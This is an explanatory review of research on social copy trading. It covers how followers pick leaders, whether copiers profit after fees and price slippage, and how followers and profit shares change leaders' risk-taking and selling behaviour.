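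*Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) studied a year of trading by 57,455 users. It found that leaders gained copiers after doing well and lost them after doing badly, and that both changes were larger for leaders who were already popular. The researchers explain this with a rule they call social sampling. A person first picks a leader to consider, with a probability proportional to the leader's popularity, and is then more likely to accept that leader if their recent performance is good. A person who rejects the leader picks again in the same way.

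The chance of ending up with a particular leader is then:

chance of copying a leader = (popularity × weight for recent result) ÷ (the same product added up over all leaders)

The weight is above a half after a good result, and one minus that number after a bad one. Suppose leader A has 90 copiers, leader B has 10, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If A has just had a bad day and B a good one, multiplying copiers by weight gives 36 for A and 6 for B, so a newcomer copies A with a probability of 86%. If A had the good day and B the bad one, the probability would be 93%. A's popularity therefore affects the choice much more than one day's results do.

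This has the same form as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. Popularity takes the place of the prior, as if 90% of copiers choosing A meant a 90% chance that A is the best leader. Krafft and colleagues proved that if popularity starts out as a fair summary of past evidence and everyone uses the rule, popularity will remain a fair summary. The group then behaves much like Thompson sampling, an effective algorithm for repeated choices under uncertainty that picks each option with the probability that it is the best, even though no individual has to study more than a few leaders. The rule matched eToro users' choices better than five alternatives, although a model based on popularity alone matched them better in a second year of data.

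In *When Influence Misleads*, Joseph, Riedl and colleagues (2025) studied 164,634 traders between April and October 2013, when the number of copiers was fairly stable. They compared each leader someone started to copy with another trader that person had not copied, and estimated how well popularity and 30-day performance predicted the choice. On the scale they used, the coefficient was 15.68 for popularity and 0.34 for performance. Copied trades returned −0.61% on average, compared with −0.07% for trades the copiers chose themselves.

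The coefficients for popularity and performance are difficult to compare directly because a few traders had huge numbers of copiers while most had hardly any, so they do not show that popularity mattered 46 times as much as performance. Popularity may also partly reflect whether the copier had seen a trader at all, since eToro displayed its top-ranked traders prominently and the comparison group included many traders the copier had probably never seen. Still, the ordering agrees with the earlier study, in which people also relied on popularity first and used performance to adjust their choice.

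The disagreement is over whether past performance contained useful information. Social sampling works if one leader is truly better than the others and good days are evidence of it. Joseph and colleagues tested whether traders' results persisted by comparing them with the same data after shuffling the order of each trader's days. The real results were no more persistent than the shuffled ones. Popularity, by contrast, changed slowly, and its average correlation with performance was only 0.11.

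If good days are luck, the same rule makes lucky leaders popular. With the weights of 0.6 and 0.4, each additional good day multiplies a leader's popularity relative to a rival by 1.5, so a leader who has ten more good days than an equally able rival ends up about 58 times as popular. That gap comes from ten days of luck and from people copying one another, so a newcomer who takes it as the judgment of thousands of people is mistaken.

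Krafft and colleagues offer some evidence that the best traders were better. The weight that best explained people's choices was consistent with how often the ten best traders had profitable days. But luck inflates the records of any ten traders picked as the best from thousands after the fact, just as it does on a leaderboard. The researchers' model also counts a day only as good or bad, so a leader who makes many small gains and then one ruinous loss would look excellent until that loss.

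*Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning* (Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues, 2021), the later, peer-reviewed version of the work, makes the more careful claim in its abstract that the rule can "in principle" combine a group's information optimally. This is compatible with the 2025 results. The rule may work well for choosing restaurants, where quality lasts from one week to the next, but badly for choosing currency traders.

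Joseph and colleagues also report two more hopeful findings. Copiers who frequently changed whom they copied did better than those who stayed put, and in a simulated platform everyone's returns rose when people paid more attention to performance. Neither result is a good reason to switch to whoever has recently performed best. The frequent switchers may have done better because they were more attentive or experienced. The simulation assumes that a trader's good performance partly carries over to the next day, but the researchers could not find this in the eToro data. They also judged traders by returns without adjusting for risk.

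### What leaders write

Many platforms let leaders post written comments, which could supply information that the numbers lack, such as the reasoning behind a trade or a warning that conditions have changed. Ammann and Schaub (2020), in *Do Individual Investors Trade on Investment-related Internet Postings?*, tested this on a European platform with 2,161 portfolios, about 29,000 comments and €234 million of copiers' transactions in 2013 and 2014.

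On the day after a leader posted a comment, copiers' net investment in the leader's portfolio was about 6% above its usual level. New investments rose by 11.6%, but withdrawals also rose, by 4.1%. Net investment stayed higher for about three weeks. By comparison, an unusually good month (one standard deviation above average) raised net investment by 3.8%.

More positive comments attracted more money, and leaders used about three times as many positive words as negative ones. Leaders were also more likely to post after their portfolios had done well, so comments tend to reinforce performance chasing.

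The comments did not help copiers find better portfolios. Neither the presence of a comment nor its tone predicted a portfolio's later returns once Ammann and Schaub adjusted for market movements and investment style. Money that copiers invested right after a comment did about as well as money invested at other times, and both did worse than a simple European index. The copiers who responded to comments were mainly people making small trades, whom the researchers take to be less experienced.

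Leaders choose when to post, so something else could have prompted both the comment and the investment. Ammann and Schaub tried to rule this out by removing comments that coincided with news or portfolio changes, and the relationship remained. When they limited the comparison to otherwise similar days with and without comments, new investments still rose, but the next-day effect on net investment was no longer statistically significant.

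They also ran an experiment in which 800 people chose between two similar profiles from the platform. In a comment on one profile, the leader predicted either above-average or below-average returns without giving reasons. That leader was chosen by 54.3% of people when the prediction was positive and 37.5% when it was negative. The gap was about 60% larger among people with the lowest financial literacy than among those with the highest.

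The experiment shows that comments can change choices, but the participants may not have been wrong to respond to them. A leader who says they expect to do badly is giving up customers, so the warning is more believable than the usual optimism. On the real platform such warnings were rare, and the comments that attracted copiers were mostly optimistic ones, which any leader has a reason to write.

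## Do copiers gain or lose money?

Copiers on average roughly broke even or lost money in the studies that tracked their trades. Researchers who compared leaders' portfolios with the stock market found that the leaders didn't beat the market on average. Some copiers still do well, and a few have done better than the leader they copied.

### What to measure

A leader's displayed return overstates what copiers earn, because copiers pay fees and often trade at worse prices. It also leaves out what they gave up by copying:

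benefit of copying = copier's return after all costs − return the same person would have earned otherwise

Suppose a leader gains 20% in a year. The copier trades at worse prices than the leader and gains 18%. A 10% profit share takes 1.8 points of that and trading fees take another 1.2, which leaves 15%. Copying added 7 percentage points if the copier would otherwise have held an index fund that rose 8%, and 25 points if the copier would otherwise have traded currencies without copying anyone and lost 10%.

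Nobody can observe what a copier would have earned without copying, so researchers compare the copier's return with a substitute, such as the return on a market index or on trades the copiers chose themselves. The comparison should account for risk, because a copier who earns more than an index by taking much more risk has not necessarily done better.

Estimates of copiers' returns need to include leaders who failed, because leaving them out makes copying look more profitable than it was. Suppose that, of ten leaders, six gain 20% in a year and four lose 60% and close their portfolios. The six portfolios still on display show an average gain of 20%, but someone who put the same amount into copying each of the ten lost 12%.

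### How a leader can profit while copiers lose

Copiers trade after the leader, and the leader's own trade may already have moved the price. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* examines this problem for meme coins, cryptocurrencies whose value depends mostly on hype. On the launch site pump.fun, a formula called a bonding curve raises a coin's price with every purchase and lowers it with every sale. *Resisting Manipulative Bots in Meme Coin Copy Trading* (2026) contains a proof that a copier who immediately repeats each of the leader's trades in the same quantity always earns a lower return than the leader. The cost of a purchase is:

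cost = k × coins bought ÷ (coins in the pool before × coins in the pool after)

Here k is a constant, and a seller receives what it would cost to buy the same coins back. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 coins and k is 1,000,000. A leader and a copier each buy 100 coins and then sell them, and nobody else trades.

| Trade | Coins in the pool before | Coins in the pool after | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
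| Leader buys 100 | 1,000 | 900 | Pays $111 |
| Copier buys 100 | 900 | 800 | Pays $139 |
| Leader sells 100 | 800 | 900 | Receives $139 |
| Copier sells 100 | 900 | 1,000 | Receives $111 |

The leader gains 25% and the copier loses 20%. The coin ends at its starting price and the leader's $28 profit comes entirely from the copier, so the leader needs someone who copies but no skill at picking coins.

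When other people also buy, the price may rise enough for both the leader and the copier to profit. The researchers tested several ways of choosing leaders on data from 6,000 coins. Standard statistical models picked leaders who made money on average, but simulated copiers of those leaders lost money. Only a system of AI agents picked leaders whose copiers also gained, by about 3% compared with 14% for the leaders.

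The penalty is less certain on exchanges where buyers and sellers post their own prices. As Jia and Sun (2027) point out in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, new offers can arrive between the leader's trade and the copier's, so a copier sometimes gets a better price.

Fees can turn a break-even result into a loss. Suppose someone copies two leaders, and one makes $200 for them while the other loses $200. With a 10% profit share, the copier pays the first leader $20 and gets nothing back from the second, so the copier is $20 down before trading fees.

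Copiers also tend to start copying a leader after the leader's best run. *What Drives Investment Flows into Social Trading Portfolios?* reports that, across more than 5,300 portfolios, good past performance attracted money almost only to the very best performers. Investors responded to raw returns, not risk-adjusted returns.

Suppose a leader with 10 copiers makes a 100% return, attracts another 990 copiers and then loses 30%. The leader's profile shows a gain of 40%, which the first 10 copiers also earned before fees. The other 990 have lost 30%. Copiers who joined Bybit leaders after the leaders were promoted to Gold may have lost money in a similar way.

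### Frequent wins and larger losses

The most favorable evidence on copiers' trades comes from Liu, Nacher and colleagues (2018), in *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading*. They analyzed 28.5 million trades that 81,300 eToro users made with real money between June 2010 and October 2012. About two-thirds of these were automatic copies of a leader's trades. Of those copies, 83% made money, a much higher share than among the trades users chose themselves.

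But the average winning copy gained only 0.177%, while the average losing copy lost about 0.9%, five times as much. At those sizes, copiers need to win 83.6% of their trades to break even. Liu and colleagues report an average return of about 0.03% per copied trade. Their rounded figures give a slightly different answer:

0.83 × 0.177% − 0.17 × 0.9% = −0.006%

Either way, the average copied trade earned almost nothing.

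Leaders can win a high share of their trades by taking small profits quickly and holding losing trades in the hope that prices recover. eToro users did tend to hold losing trades longer than winning ones, though less so for trades copied automatically. A high success rate was therefore a poor sign that a trader was profitable. Users who made money overall outnumbered those who lost money only among users who won more than about 95% of their trades.

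Users could also copy a single trade without copying everything the leader did. These trades, which made up only 0.6% of the total, lost money on average and did worse than the trades users chose themselves.

Liu and colleagues also found that 85.2% of users lost money overall. That figure includes people who never copied anyone, so it isn't a loss rate for copiers. A claimed loss rate for copiers deserves no weight unless it has a traceable source that states who was counted, over what period and after which costs.

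The eToro results from 2013 are less favorable. Joseph and colleagues found that copied trades lost more on average than the copiers' own trades. This comparison is fairly close to the ideal one because the same people made both kinds of trade, though they may copy in different markets or with different leverage than they use themselves. The 27% of traders who never copied earned about 0.01% per trade, which was better than copiers did on their own trades and suggests that weaker traders were more likely to copy.

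The two studies cover different years and seem to average differently. Liu and colleagues appear to count every trade equally, so people who copied thousands of trades dominate the result. Joseph and colleagues averaged each person's trades, then counted every person equally. If people who copied only a few trades did worse, the second method would give a worse figure for the same data. Neither average shows how much money copiers lost in total, because a $10 trade counts as much as a $10,000 one.

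Joseph and colleagues also counted only trades that had closed. This makes results look better than they are when a leader keeps large losing trades open.

### Does choosing the best performers help?

An average over all copied trades could hide a good strategy that few people use. In *To follow or not to follow*, Dorfleitner, Fischer and colleagues (2018) tested what investors would have earned by using different rules to choose leaders. Picking the leaders with the highest accumulated returns led to heavy losses. Considering the Sharpe ratio improved the results, but only sophisticated rules that used information on the leaders' risk made money.

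After transaction costs, even those rules earned no more than the Carhart four-factor model predicted. The model adjusts for risk by estimating what an investor would have earned from the same exposure to the overall stock market, small companies, cheap stocks and stocks that had recently risen. A copier who made money with the best rule could therefore have expected about as much from funds that track those four factors.

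Leaders with more copiers or more invested money did not earn higher returns, which is further evidence against using popularity as a guide. Leaders who traded very actively earned less.

*Benefits from social trading?* (2016) similarly reports that wikifolios, leaders' portfolios that investors can buy as certificates, did not outperform the market on average. The best performers earned significant excess returns over short periods. This is some evidence of skill, but copiers can profit from it only if they identify those portfolios early enough.

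Average returns are also a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Paul (2015) used transactions from four major platforms and found relatively high tail risk, meaning extreme losses were more likely than the ordinary ups and downs would suggest.

### A live test with $20

Jia and Sun tested copying on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. They looked for accounts whose record over the previous 90 and 180 days included a minimum number of settled bets and a success rate of at least 60% to 65%. Their software then copied selected purchases within five minutes.

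The software ran in two ways in October 2026. The paper version simulated purchases using the prices and quantities on offer at the time. The live version started six days later and spent real money, about $1 per purchase. Both used digital tokens, which the table counts as one dollar each.

| | Paper | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | 283 | 20 |
| Money spent | $693.46 | $20.36 |
| Profit or loss | +$44.18 | −$3.04 |
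| Profit or loss on the 18 trades that both completed | −$3.23 | −$3.19 |

Only the paper version made a profit, and that profit came from a single cryptocurrency bet that made $56.07. Without it, the paper version would have lost $11.89. The live version, which used real money, skipped the bet because of a check on data quality. The two versions did almost equally badly on the trades they had in common.

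The test therefore doesn't show that paper trading exaggerates returns, but it does show that copiers often pay more than leaders. In the live test, 13 of the 20 purchases cost more per share than the leader had paid, and two cost less. The median difference was one cent, which adds 2% to the cost of a 50-cent share.

Twenty purchases of about $1 each are far too few to estimate what copying on Polymarket earns in the long run. One losing bet can cost the full dollar, so the loss would have been a profit if a few bets had turned out differently.

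Jia and Sun also checked whether good results lasted, using weekly data on 1,088 of the accounts. Accounts that made money one week had 2.63 times the odds of making money the next week as the others. Much of this pattern came from accounts with no profit or loss in the earlier week. Without them, the researchers' fullest model ranked a profitable account above an unprofitable one only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some leaders on Polymarket may be skilled, but one week's profit only weakly predicts the next week's, and copiers still pay fees and the higher prices.

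### Could watchful copiers leave in time?

Copying would be safer if copiers could spot warning signs, such as a leader borrowing more or adding money to losing trades, and stop copying before the leader's account collapsed. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, tested whether they can on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange with public trading records.

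Peng started with 37,895 accounts from the exchange's leaderboard and kept the 10,395 that had held at least $25,000 at some point before June 2025. Peng treated these as leaders worth copying, whether or not anyone copied them, and followed them for 11 months. Accounts that later failed stayed in the sample.

An account counted as a collapse if it met three conditions:

- Its value fell more than 70% from its peak.
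- It did not recover to 80% of that peak within 30 days.
- Trading losses explained at least half of the fall.

The last condition matters because 65% of the apparent collapses were withdrawals. If a leader withdraws $70,000 from a $100,000 account and loses $10,000, the account falls 80%, but a copier who started with $100,000 loses far less.

Peng excluded collapses on days when at least 3% of active accounts crashed, because a market-wide crash is weak evidence about an individual leader. That left 2,621 collapses, about one for every four accounts.

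Peng had enough data on 2,477 of them to compare when the leader's behavior worsened with when the account first fell 10% below its peak. Peng counted behavior as worse if the leader sharply increased leverage, added to losing trades at high leverage, or used far fewer stop orders, which automatically close a trade at a set loss.

| What happened | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior worsened before the 10% drop | 216 | 9% |
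| Behavior worsened at the same time or later | 546 | 22% |
| No sign of worse behavior | 1,706 | 69% |
| No measurable 10% drop in the available records | 9 | Under 1% |

Among the 216 accounts with an early warning, the median warning came 13 days before the drop. But across all accounts where Peng could date both events, behavior worsened a median of 8 days after the drop.

Peng then built a detector that combined signs of rising exposure, weaker discipline and emotional trading. Peng fixed its settings before testing it on 990 collapsed accounts and 404 stable ones, to avoid adjusting them to fit the results. Given one account of each kind, the detector would rank the collapsed one as riskier 49% of the time, no better than chance. It gave early warning of only 2% of collapses and raised false alarms on 4% of stable accounts.

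A simpler alarm for unusually high leverage did slightly better. It caught 10.5% of collapses and gave false alarms on 7.4% of stable accounts, so a copier who relied on it would still miss about nine collapses in ten.

Some of the 69% of collapses that came without a warning sign may still have been foreseeable. Peng looked for changes in behavior, so a leader who had always been reckless would show none. A copier could have avoided that leader by checking leverage at the start, though the study doesn't test how well that would work.

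Some warnings may also have been missed because the data was incomplete. Peng estimated each account's leverage from its pattern of orders because the true figure wasn't available. Data on signs of discipline, such as stop orders, was patchy. Of the 216 early warnings, 215 came from the leverage estimate, perhaps because the other signs were harder to measure.

The timing is also uncertain, because Hyperliquid provides only a coarse history of account values. All three dates that Peng excluded as market-wide crashes fall on a Wednesday, which suggests that many of the values were recorded weekly. If so, the order of two events a few days apart may be wrong.

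Peng works at Mnemox AI, which is named on the paper, and has previously worked on trading agents that monitor themselves. Commercial interest would more naturally favor a working detector, so the negative result is less suspect than a positive one would be. An earlier, smaller version of the project reported a useful detector, but it counted withdrawals as collapses. Other researchers still need to repeat the test on other exchanges.

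Peng recommends that copiers watch the account's value instead and stop copying after a set loss. An automatic loss limit can do this without constant attention, but it acts only after losses have begun and may sell just before a recovery. Peng's results don't show how often a limit would make copiers abandon leaders who later recovered.

### The copiers who stayed

In 2026, thousands of people kept using Autopilot to copy the disclosed stock holdings of Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by the AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner, even after the fund had a large loss. Klotter (2026) reports in *13F-Filing* that the fund gained 439% in the first half of the year and lost 67% in July. Someone who invested $100 in the fund in January would have had $539 at the end of June and about $178 a month later. Someone who invested at the start of July would have lost two-thirds of their money.

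Autopilot's users lost much less than the fund because they copied Aschenbrenner's choice of stocks but not his use of borrowed money. Their version fell about 30% in July, according to *5,000 investors still copy the AI trader who blew up* (Stanciuc, 2026). The fund had borrowed, and its lenders' demands forced it to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a 10% discount.

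Users had put about $32 million into the Autopilot version since March. They withdrew $3 million to $5 million when the trouble began, but more than 5,000 people kept about $28 million in it. By August 6 the portfolio had risen 35% from its low and was 53.4% above its starting value in March. People who had joined shortly before July had done far worse than that.

It's hard to tell how many of the 5,000 deliberately chose to stay. Some may have wanted to keep the stocks and regarded the fund's borrowing as a separate problem. Others may have done nothing, which is enough to remain a copier. Both groups gained from the early recovery, so those gains don't show that staying was good judgment.

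Copiers also had little chance to react to the leader's decisions. Autopilot relies on quarterly filings, and the one listing the fund's holdings at the end of September appeared only in mid-November. Copiers could therefore hold stocks for months after the fund had sold them. The cloud-computing company Nebius made up about 30% of the copied portfolio in August, and its shares fell 35% in October. If its weight hadn't changed, that fall alone would have cost copiers about 10% of their money.

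In November, Klotter reported that the fund had shrunk by 92%, from $20.24 billion to $1.58 billion. Much of that drop was not an investment loss, because the figures compare the stocks listed in two filings and the fund sold most of its portfolio to Citadel between them. *Nach 65 Prozent Quartalsverlust* (2026), an article on the German financial site finanzen.net, puts the fund's third-quarter loss at about 65%. Neither percentage measures what Autopilot's users lost, since they held a different portfolio without the fund's borrowing.

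## What do leaders do once they have followers?

In the one large field experiment on the subject, traders who gained followers traded more, used more leverage and earned lower returns. A profit share also gives leaders a financial reason to take risks, because they keep part of their copiers' gains and bear none of their losses. Risk-shifting means taking more risk because an audience is watching or because someone else bears much of the loss.

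Ordinary platform data rarely show whether having an audience changes how a leader trades. The losses that followed promotion to Gold on Bybit, for example, may only have been the end of a lucky run. A better test is to give followers to some traders, chosen at random, and not to others.

### An experiment with artificial followers

In a 2023 experiment, a large cryptocurrency platform randomly picked 12,000 active traders and used artificial accounts to follow about three-quarters of them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyzed the results in *Social Audience Size as a Reference Point*.

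On this platform, followers got a notification whenever the trader made a trade. Traders could see how many followers they had but not who they were, and they got a notification when someone new followed them. The platform paid traders nothing for sharing their trades, so an extra follower brought them no income, nor did it give them anyone else's money to manage. The experiment therefore measures the effect of an audience separately from the effect of copiers' money. A trader might still have hoped to profit from popularity in other ways, such as by selling a course.

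The company divided the traders at the median of nine followers. Over four weeks, it gave some traders extra followers, one a week if they had nine or fewer and nine a week if they had more. The rest received none.

| First four weeks | No artificial followers | Artificial followers added |
|---|---|---|
| Average return | 15.3% | −0.8% |
| Average leverage | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Positions opened | 29.5 | 34.0 |
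| Share of positions that made money | 47.7% | 45.9% |

The average return was 16 percentage points lower among traders who gained followers, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Returns fell from 11.0% to −7.3% for traders who started with few followers, and from 18.8% to 4.7% for those who started with more.

These averages are a poor guide to what a typical trader earned. Across all 12,000 traders, the median return in those four weeks was −43%, but a few enormous gains, the highest over 3,300%, pulled the average up to 3%. When Xu and colleagues left out inactive traders and everyone who had gained or lost more than 90%, the difference fell to 8.2 points.

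The smaller figure is less sensitive to a few lucky traders, but it may not be more accurate. If gaining followers led more traders to lose almost everything, this calculation excludes those harmed most. Leverage and the number of positions each rose by about 15%, and these changes in behavior are more reliable than either estimate of returns because a few extreme results affect them much less.

Higher leverage alone cannot explain the lower average return, since it would have magnified a 15.3% gain. The traders must also have chosen worse trades or paid more in trading costs. The fall in the share of profitable positions suggests that worse trades were at least part of the reason.

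Xu and colleagues think the new followers made traders overconfident. Their evidence is that traders who had made money the week before reacted more strongly. New followers lowered these traders' weekly return by 5.4 points, compared with 1.4 points for other traders, and raised their leverage about twice as much. Someone who gains money and followers at the same time can easily take the followers as proof of skill. The researchers didn't measure confidence directly, so this explanation is an inference.

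They found no significant effect on the returns of the 10% of traders who had been on the platform longest. Experience may protect people, but the estimate is also less precise because the group is so small. A separate experiment during a market downturn gave results similar to the main one.

### Taking the followers away

The company then divided the traders who had gained followers into three roughly equal groups. Over the next four weeks, it removed followers from one group at the same weekly rate, kept adding them to another and stopped intervening in the third.

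| Second four weeks | No further intervention | Followers removed | More followers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 34.4% | 22.2% | 26.5% |
| Average leverage | 3.62 | 3.95 | 3.76 |
| Positions opened | 28.9 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Share of positions that made money | 47.1% | 46.3% | 45.9% |

Traders who lost followers did worse and took more risk than those the company left alone, although average returns in all three groups were higher than in the first four weeks. Traders who kept gaining followers also had lower returns than those left alone, but the difference was not statistically significant in the full sample. With extreme results and inactive traders excluded, removing followers and adding more each reduced returns by about 3.2 points.

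Xu and colleagues use prospect theory to explain the effect of losing followers. The theory holds that people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. A trader used to having 14 followers may experience a drop to 13 as a loss and take risks to win that follower back. They also found an additional effect when the follower count lost a digit, for example by dropping from 10 to 9. Weekly returns were then a further 4.6 points lower, and leverage was 0.77 higher.

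They conclude that the effects of gaining followers are not reversible, but their figures suggest that the extra risk-taking disappeared among traders who saw no further intervention, even though the company had not taken their extra followers away. In the second four weeks, these traders used leverage of 3.62 and opened 29 positions. The averages for all 12,000 traders imply that those who never received artificial followers used leverage of about 3.66 and opened about 30 positions in the same period.

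Traders therefore seem to have reacted more to changes in their follower count, in either direction, than to its size. A leader may calm down once the count stabilizes, but one who has just reached the first page of a leaderboard is likely to be gaining followers quickly.

### What a profit share adds

Copiers bring money as well as attention. The leader's result over one period, before trading fees, is:

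leader's result = W × r + s × A × max(r, 0)

W is the leader's own money, A is the copiers' money, s is the profit share and r is the return on both. max(r, 0) equals r when r is positive and zero otherwise.

A leader might have $100 of their own money, $10,000 from copiers and a 10% profit share. The leader can take a sure gain of 1% or a bet that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 60%.

| | Leader | Copiers, after the profit share |
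|---|---|---|
| Sure gain of 1% | +$11 | +$90 |
| Bet succeeds | +$550 | +$4,500 |
| Bet fails | −$60 | −$6,000 |
| Average result of the bet | +$245 | −$750 |

The bet loses 5% on average, but the leader expects to earn 22 times as much from it as from the sure gain. All of that advantage comes from the profit share. Without copiers, the leader would lose an average of $5 on the bet.

The same formula shows how strongly any leader's incentives favor gambling. A gain of 1% earns the leader 1% of W plus the profit share on A, while a loss of 1% costs only 1% of W. Dividing the first amount by the second gives:

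weight of gains relative to losses = 1 + s × A ÷ W

In this example, the weight is 11. Even a bet with a 16% chance of gaining 50% and an 84% chance of losing everything would, on average, earn the leader $4 and cost the copiers $7,680.

The weight grows as copiers arrive. If the leader's own stake stays at $100, the weight is 2 with $1,000 of copiers' money and 101 with $100,000. A leader who started with sensible incentives can therefore acquire bad ones just by becoming popular. A larger stake reduces the weight.

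A leader can use leverage to increase this income without any skill at predicting prices. Suppose a price is equally likely to rise or fall by 10%. The leader in the example earns $50 on average without leverage and $250 at fivefold leverage. The copiers lose the same amounts on average, because the bet is fair and the profit share only moves money from them to the leader.

Some platforms use a high-water mark, so the leader earns a performance fee only when the portfolio rises above its previous peak. This prevents a leader from charging twice for the same gains. But if a portfolio falls from $100 to $60, it must gain 67% before the leader earns another fee. Until then, small, steady gains earn the leader nothing, so a leader may prefer to gamble. Oehler and Schneider (2022), in *Social trading*, cite research by Doering and Jonen that found that leaders took more risk as they approached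 the mark.

Leaders who receive a fixed percentage of the money their copiers invest don't have this exact incentive, because their fee also falls when copiers lose money. They may still gamble to climb the rankings, since most new money goes to the leaders at the top.

### When reputation outweighs the gamble

Xu and colleagues found that traders became less careful once they had an audience, though they also describe a reason to expect the opposite. A leader who loses copiers' money may also lose the copiers and any future income from them, so an audience could make traders more careful to protect their reputations.

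The example above can include this concern. Let V be what the leader expects to earn in later periods by keeping the copiers. The sure gain is worth $11 + V. If a failed bet drives away every copier and a successful one keeps them, the bet is worth $245 + V ÷ 2. The leader should then take the sure gain only if V is more than $468, or about 43 periods of earning $11.

If a period is a week, the leader must expect to keep the copiers for around ten months before playing safe is worth more than gambling, but many portfolios on TraderWagon lasted only a few days. Having more copiers barely changes this, because it raises both the reward for gambling and the income from playing safe. Reputation therefore restrains leaders who plan to stay a long time, whether or not they are popular.

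The calculation favors the reputation argument because it ignores the new copiers a 50% gain would attract and assumes that failure ends the leader's career. A leader who can close a losing portfolio and start another has less to lose from failure.

The formula also leaves out pride and conscience. Some leaders may find it painful to lose a stranger's savings even if they lose no money themselves. The formula describes only a leader's financial incentives, so evidence on actual leaders is needed to show whether they act on them.

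### Losing trades and what the audience sees

Much of that evidence concerns the disposition effect, the tendency to sell winning investments too soon and hold losing ones too long. People often hold a losing investment because selling it would mean admitting a mistake. An audience could make that admission harder, or it could make keeping the investment more embarrassing.

*Investment Transparency and the Disposition Effect* (Danbolt, Eshraghi and Lukas, 2022) found that publicity reduced the disposition effect. The study covered 10,604 portfolios on wikifolio, a European platform where leaders run virtual portfolios, mostly of stocks. A portfolio starts in a private test phase. The leader can then publish it, which reveals all its past trades, and can later open it to investors if at least ten people have expressed interest.

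On days when leaders sold something, they were about 8 percentage points more likely to sell any given winning position than any given losing one. This gap was about 35% smaller in portfolios open to investors than in private ones. It also shrank as leaders managed more money, whereas it would be expected to grow if responsibility for other people's savings made leaders hold on to losing positions.

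Leaders chose when to publish, so they may have already differed from other traders or improved with practice. Danbolt and colleagues found little support for either explanation. Test portfolios that leaders never published showed much the same bias as those they later published. Leaders' most recent portfolios also resembled their first ones, and the bias fell again when the portfolio became public. Leaders sold more losers in the days just after a portfolio entered a new phase, although the researchers had expected them to do so beforehand.

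*Does a scopic regime erode the disposition effect?* (Gemayel and Preda, 2018) also supports the idea that scrutiny helps. Gemayel and Preda proposed that constant observation drives traders to limit their losses. According to Oehler and Schneider, the study found a weaker disposition effect among leaders than among traders in a traditional setting.

Research on eToro suggests the opposite. *Social media interactions and biases in investment decisions* (Pelster and Romero Gonzalez, 2016) analyzed about 26.5 million trades that 79,922 people made in 2012. Leaders were less likely to close a trade that many people were copying and more likely to add money to it, especially when it was losing. According to Oehler and Schneider, a 2018 study by Pelster and Hofmann also found that the disposition effect increased with the number of people copying a leader.

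The eToro results may reflect pay as well as attention, because the platform paid leaders for having copiers. The comparison was also not randomized, and leaders who hold losing trades may attract copiers because their records show few realized losses. Pelster and Romero Gonzalez found that copiers tended to choose leaders with a strong disposition effect, so the bias could be partly a cause of popularity as well as a result of it.

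Glaser and Risius's *Effects of transparency* links the disposition effect among leaders on ZuluTrade to the attention they received from people who had invested in their strategies. In an article for LSE Business Review, the pair describe how they analysed more than 400,000 trades by 178 leaders. They found that leaders closed a larger share of their trades at a profit on the day after copiers put more money into their strategies. Glaser and Risius think leaders took profits early to please their new investors, and they conclude that close monitoring can harm copiers.

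The ZuluTrade results are evidence against Glaser and Risius's argument, cited by Xu and colleagues, that reputation encourages good performance. The evidence is not conclusive, because new money may arrive when a leader's open trades are already doing well. The leader would then have more winning trades to close the next day, even without any wish to impress.

Danbolt and colleagues suggest that the findings differ because the platforms display different information. Wikifolio shows each current holding in green if it has gained and red if it has lost, and updates the values every ten seconds, so a losing stock stays conspicuous until the leader sells it. eToro gives more prominence to the share of closed trades that made money, and a losing trade doesn't count toward that figure while it is open.

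Suppose a leader has closed eight profitable trades and still holds two losing ones. If the leader's page shows the success rate of closed trades, selling the losers would lower it from 100% to 80%, so a leader who wants to look good would keep them. If the page shows current holdings instead, that leader would sell the losers to remove two red entries.

This explanation fits the results from all three platforms, but the platforms differ in other ways. Leaders on eToro and ZuluTrade mostly traded currencies, and eToro users closed more than half of their trades within a day. Wikifolio's leaders mostly traded stocks, which people tend to hold for longer. A platform could test the explanation directly by showing the same kinds of portfolio in different ways to randomly chosen leaders.

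If the explanation is right, a weaker disposition effect does not necessarily mean better judgment. Danbolt and colleagues consider that some leaders may be window dressing, or rearranging their portfolios to impress people who view them. They relied on earlier research that found the disposition effect costly for investors, and did not test whether the leaders who sold their losers went on to earn more.

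### Lottery-like stocks at both ends of the ranking

Leaders can sell their losing stocks and still gamble on new ones. Oehler and Schneider looked for gambling in 24,101 wikifolio portfolios, using data from December 2011 to February 2019. They counted a stock as lottery-like if it was in the cheaper half of the stocks available on the platform and in the upper half on two other measures: how much its price moved for reasons specific to that stock, and how strongly those movements were skewed toward rare, very large gains.

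They then ranked the portfolios by past returns and divided them into ten groups. Lottery-like stocks made up a larger share of trades in the best and worst groups than in the middle. They estimated the difference at just under 2 percentage points.

Leaders at the bottom might be gambling to catch up, while those at the top might be overconfident. But the pattern could also arise without anyone changing their behavior, because leaders who always trade such stocks often finish near the top or bottom.

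Oehler and Schneider's own results suggest that this accounts for much of the pattern. When they compared each portfolio only with itself at other times, the difference shrank to well under 1 percentage point, though it remained statistically significant. So a copier who picks from the top of the ranking is more likely to get a habitual gambler, but success itself seems to have only a slight effect on how much a leader gambles.

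The evidence is more worrying for leaders who have fallen behind. Oehler and Schneider found that these leaders bought more lottery-like stocks than they sold, which increased their copiers' exposure to these stocks. A rise in trading alone would not have shown this, because selling also counts as trading. The result matches what the profit-share formula predicts for someone with little to lose. It may understate the problem, because the data omit leaders who had disappeared from the platform, many of whom had probably done badly.

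One finding fits the formula less well. Leaders on wikifolio don't have to invest any of their own money, but those who invest a certain amount in their portfolio receive a "Real Money" label. Leaders with the label traded slightly more lottery-like stocks, by about 0.8 percentage points, when they should have traded fewer if leaders gambled only because others bore the losses.

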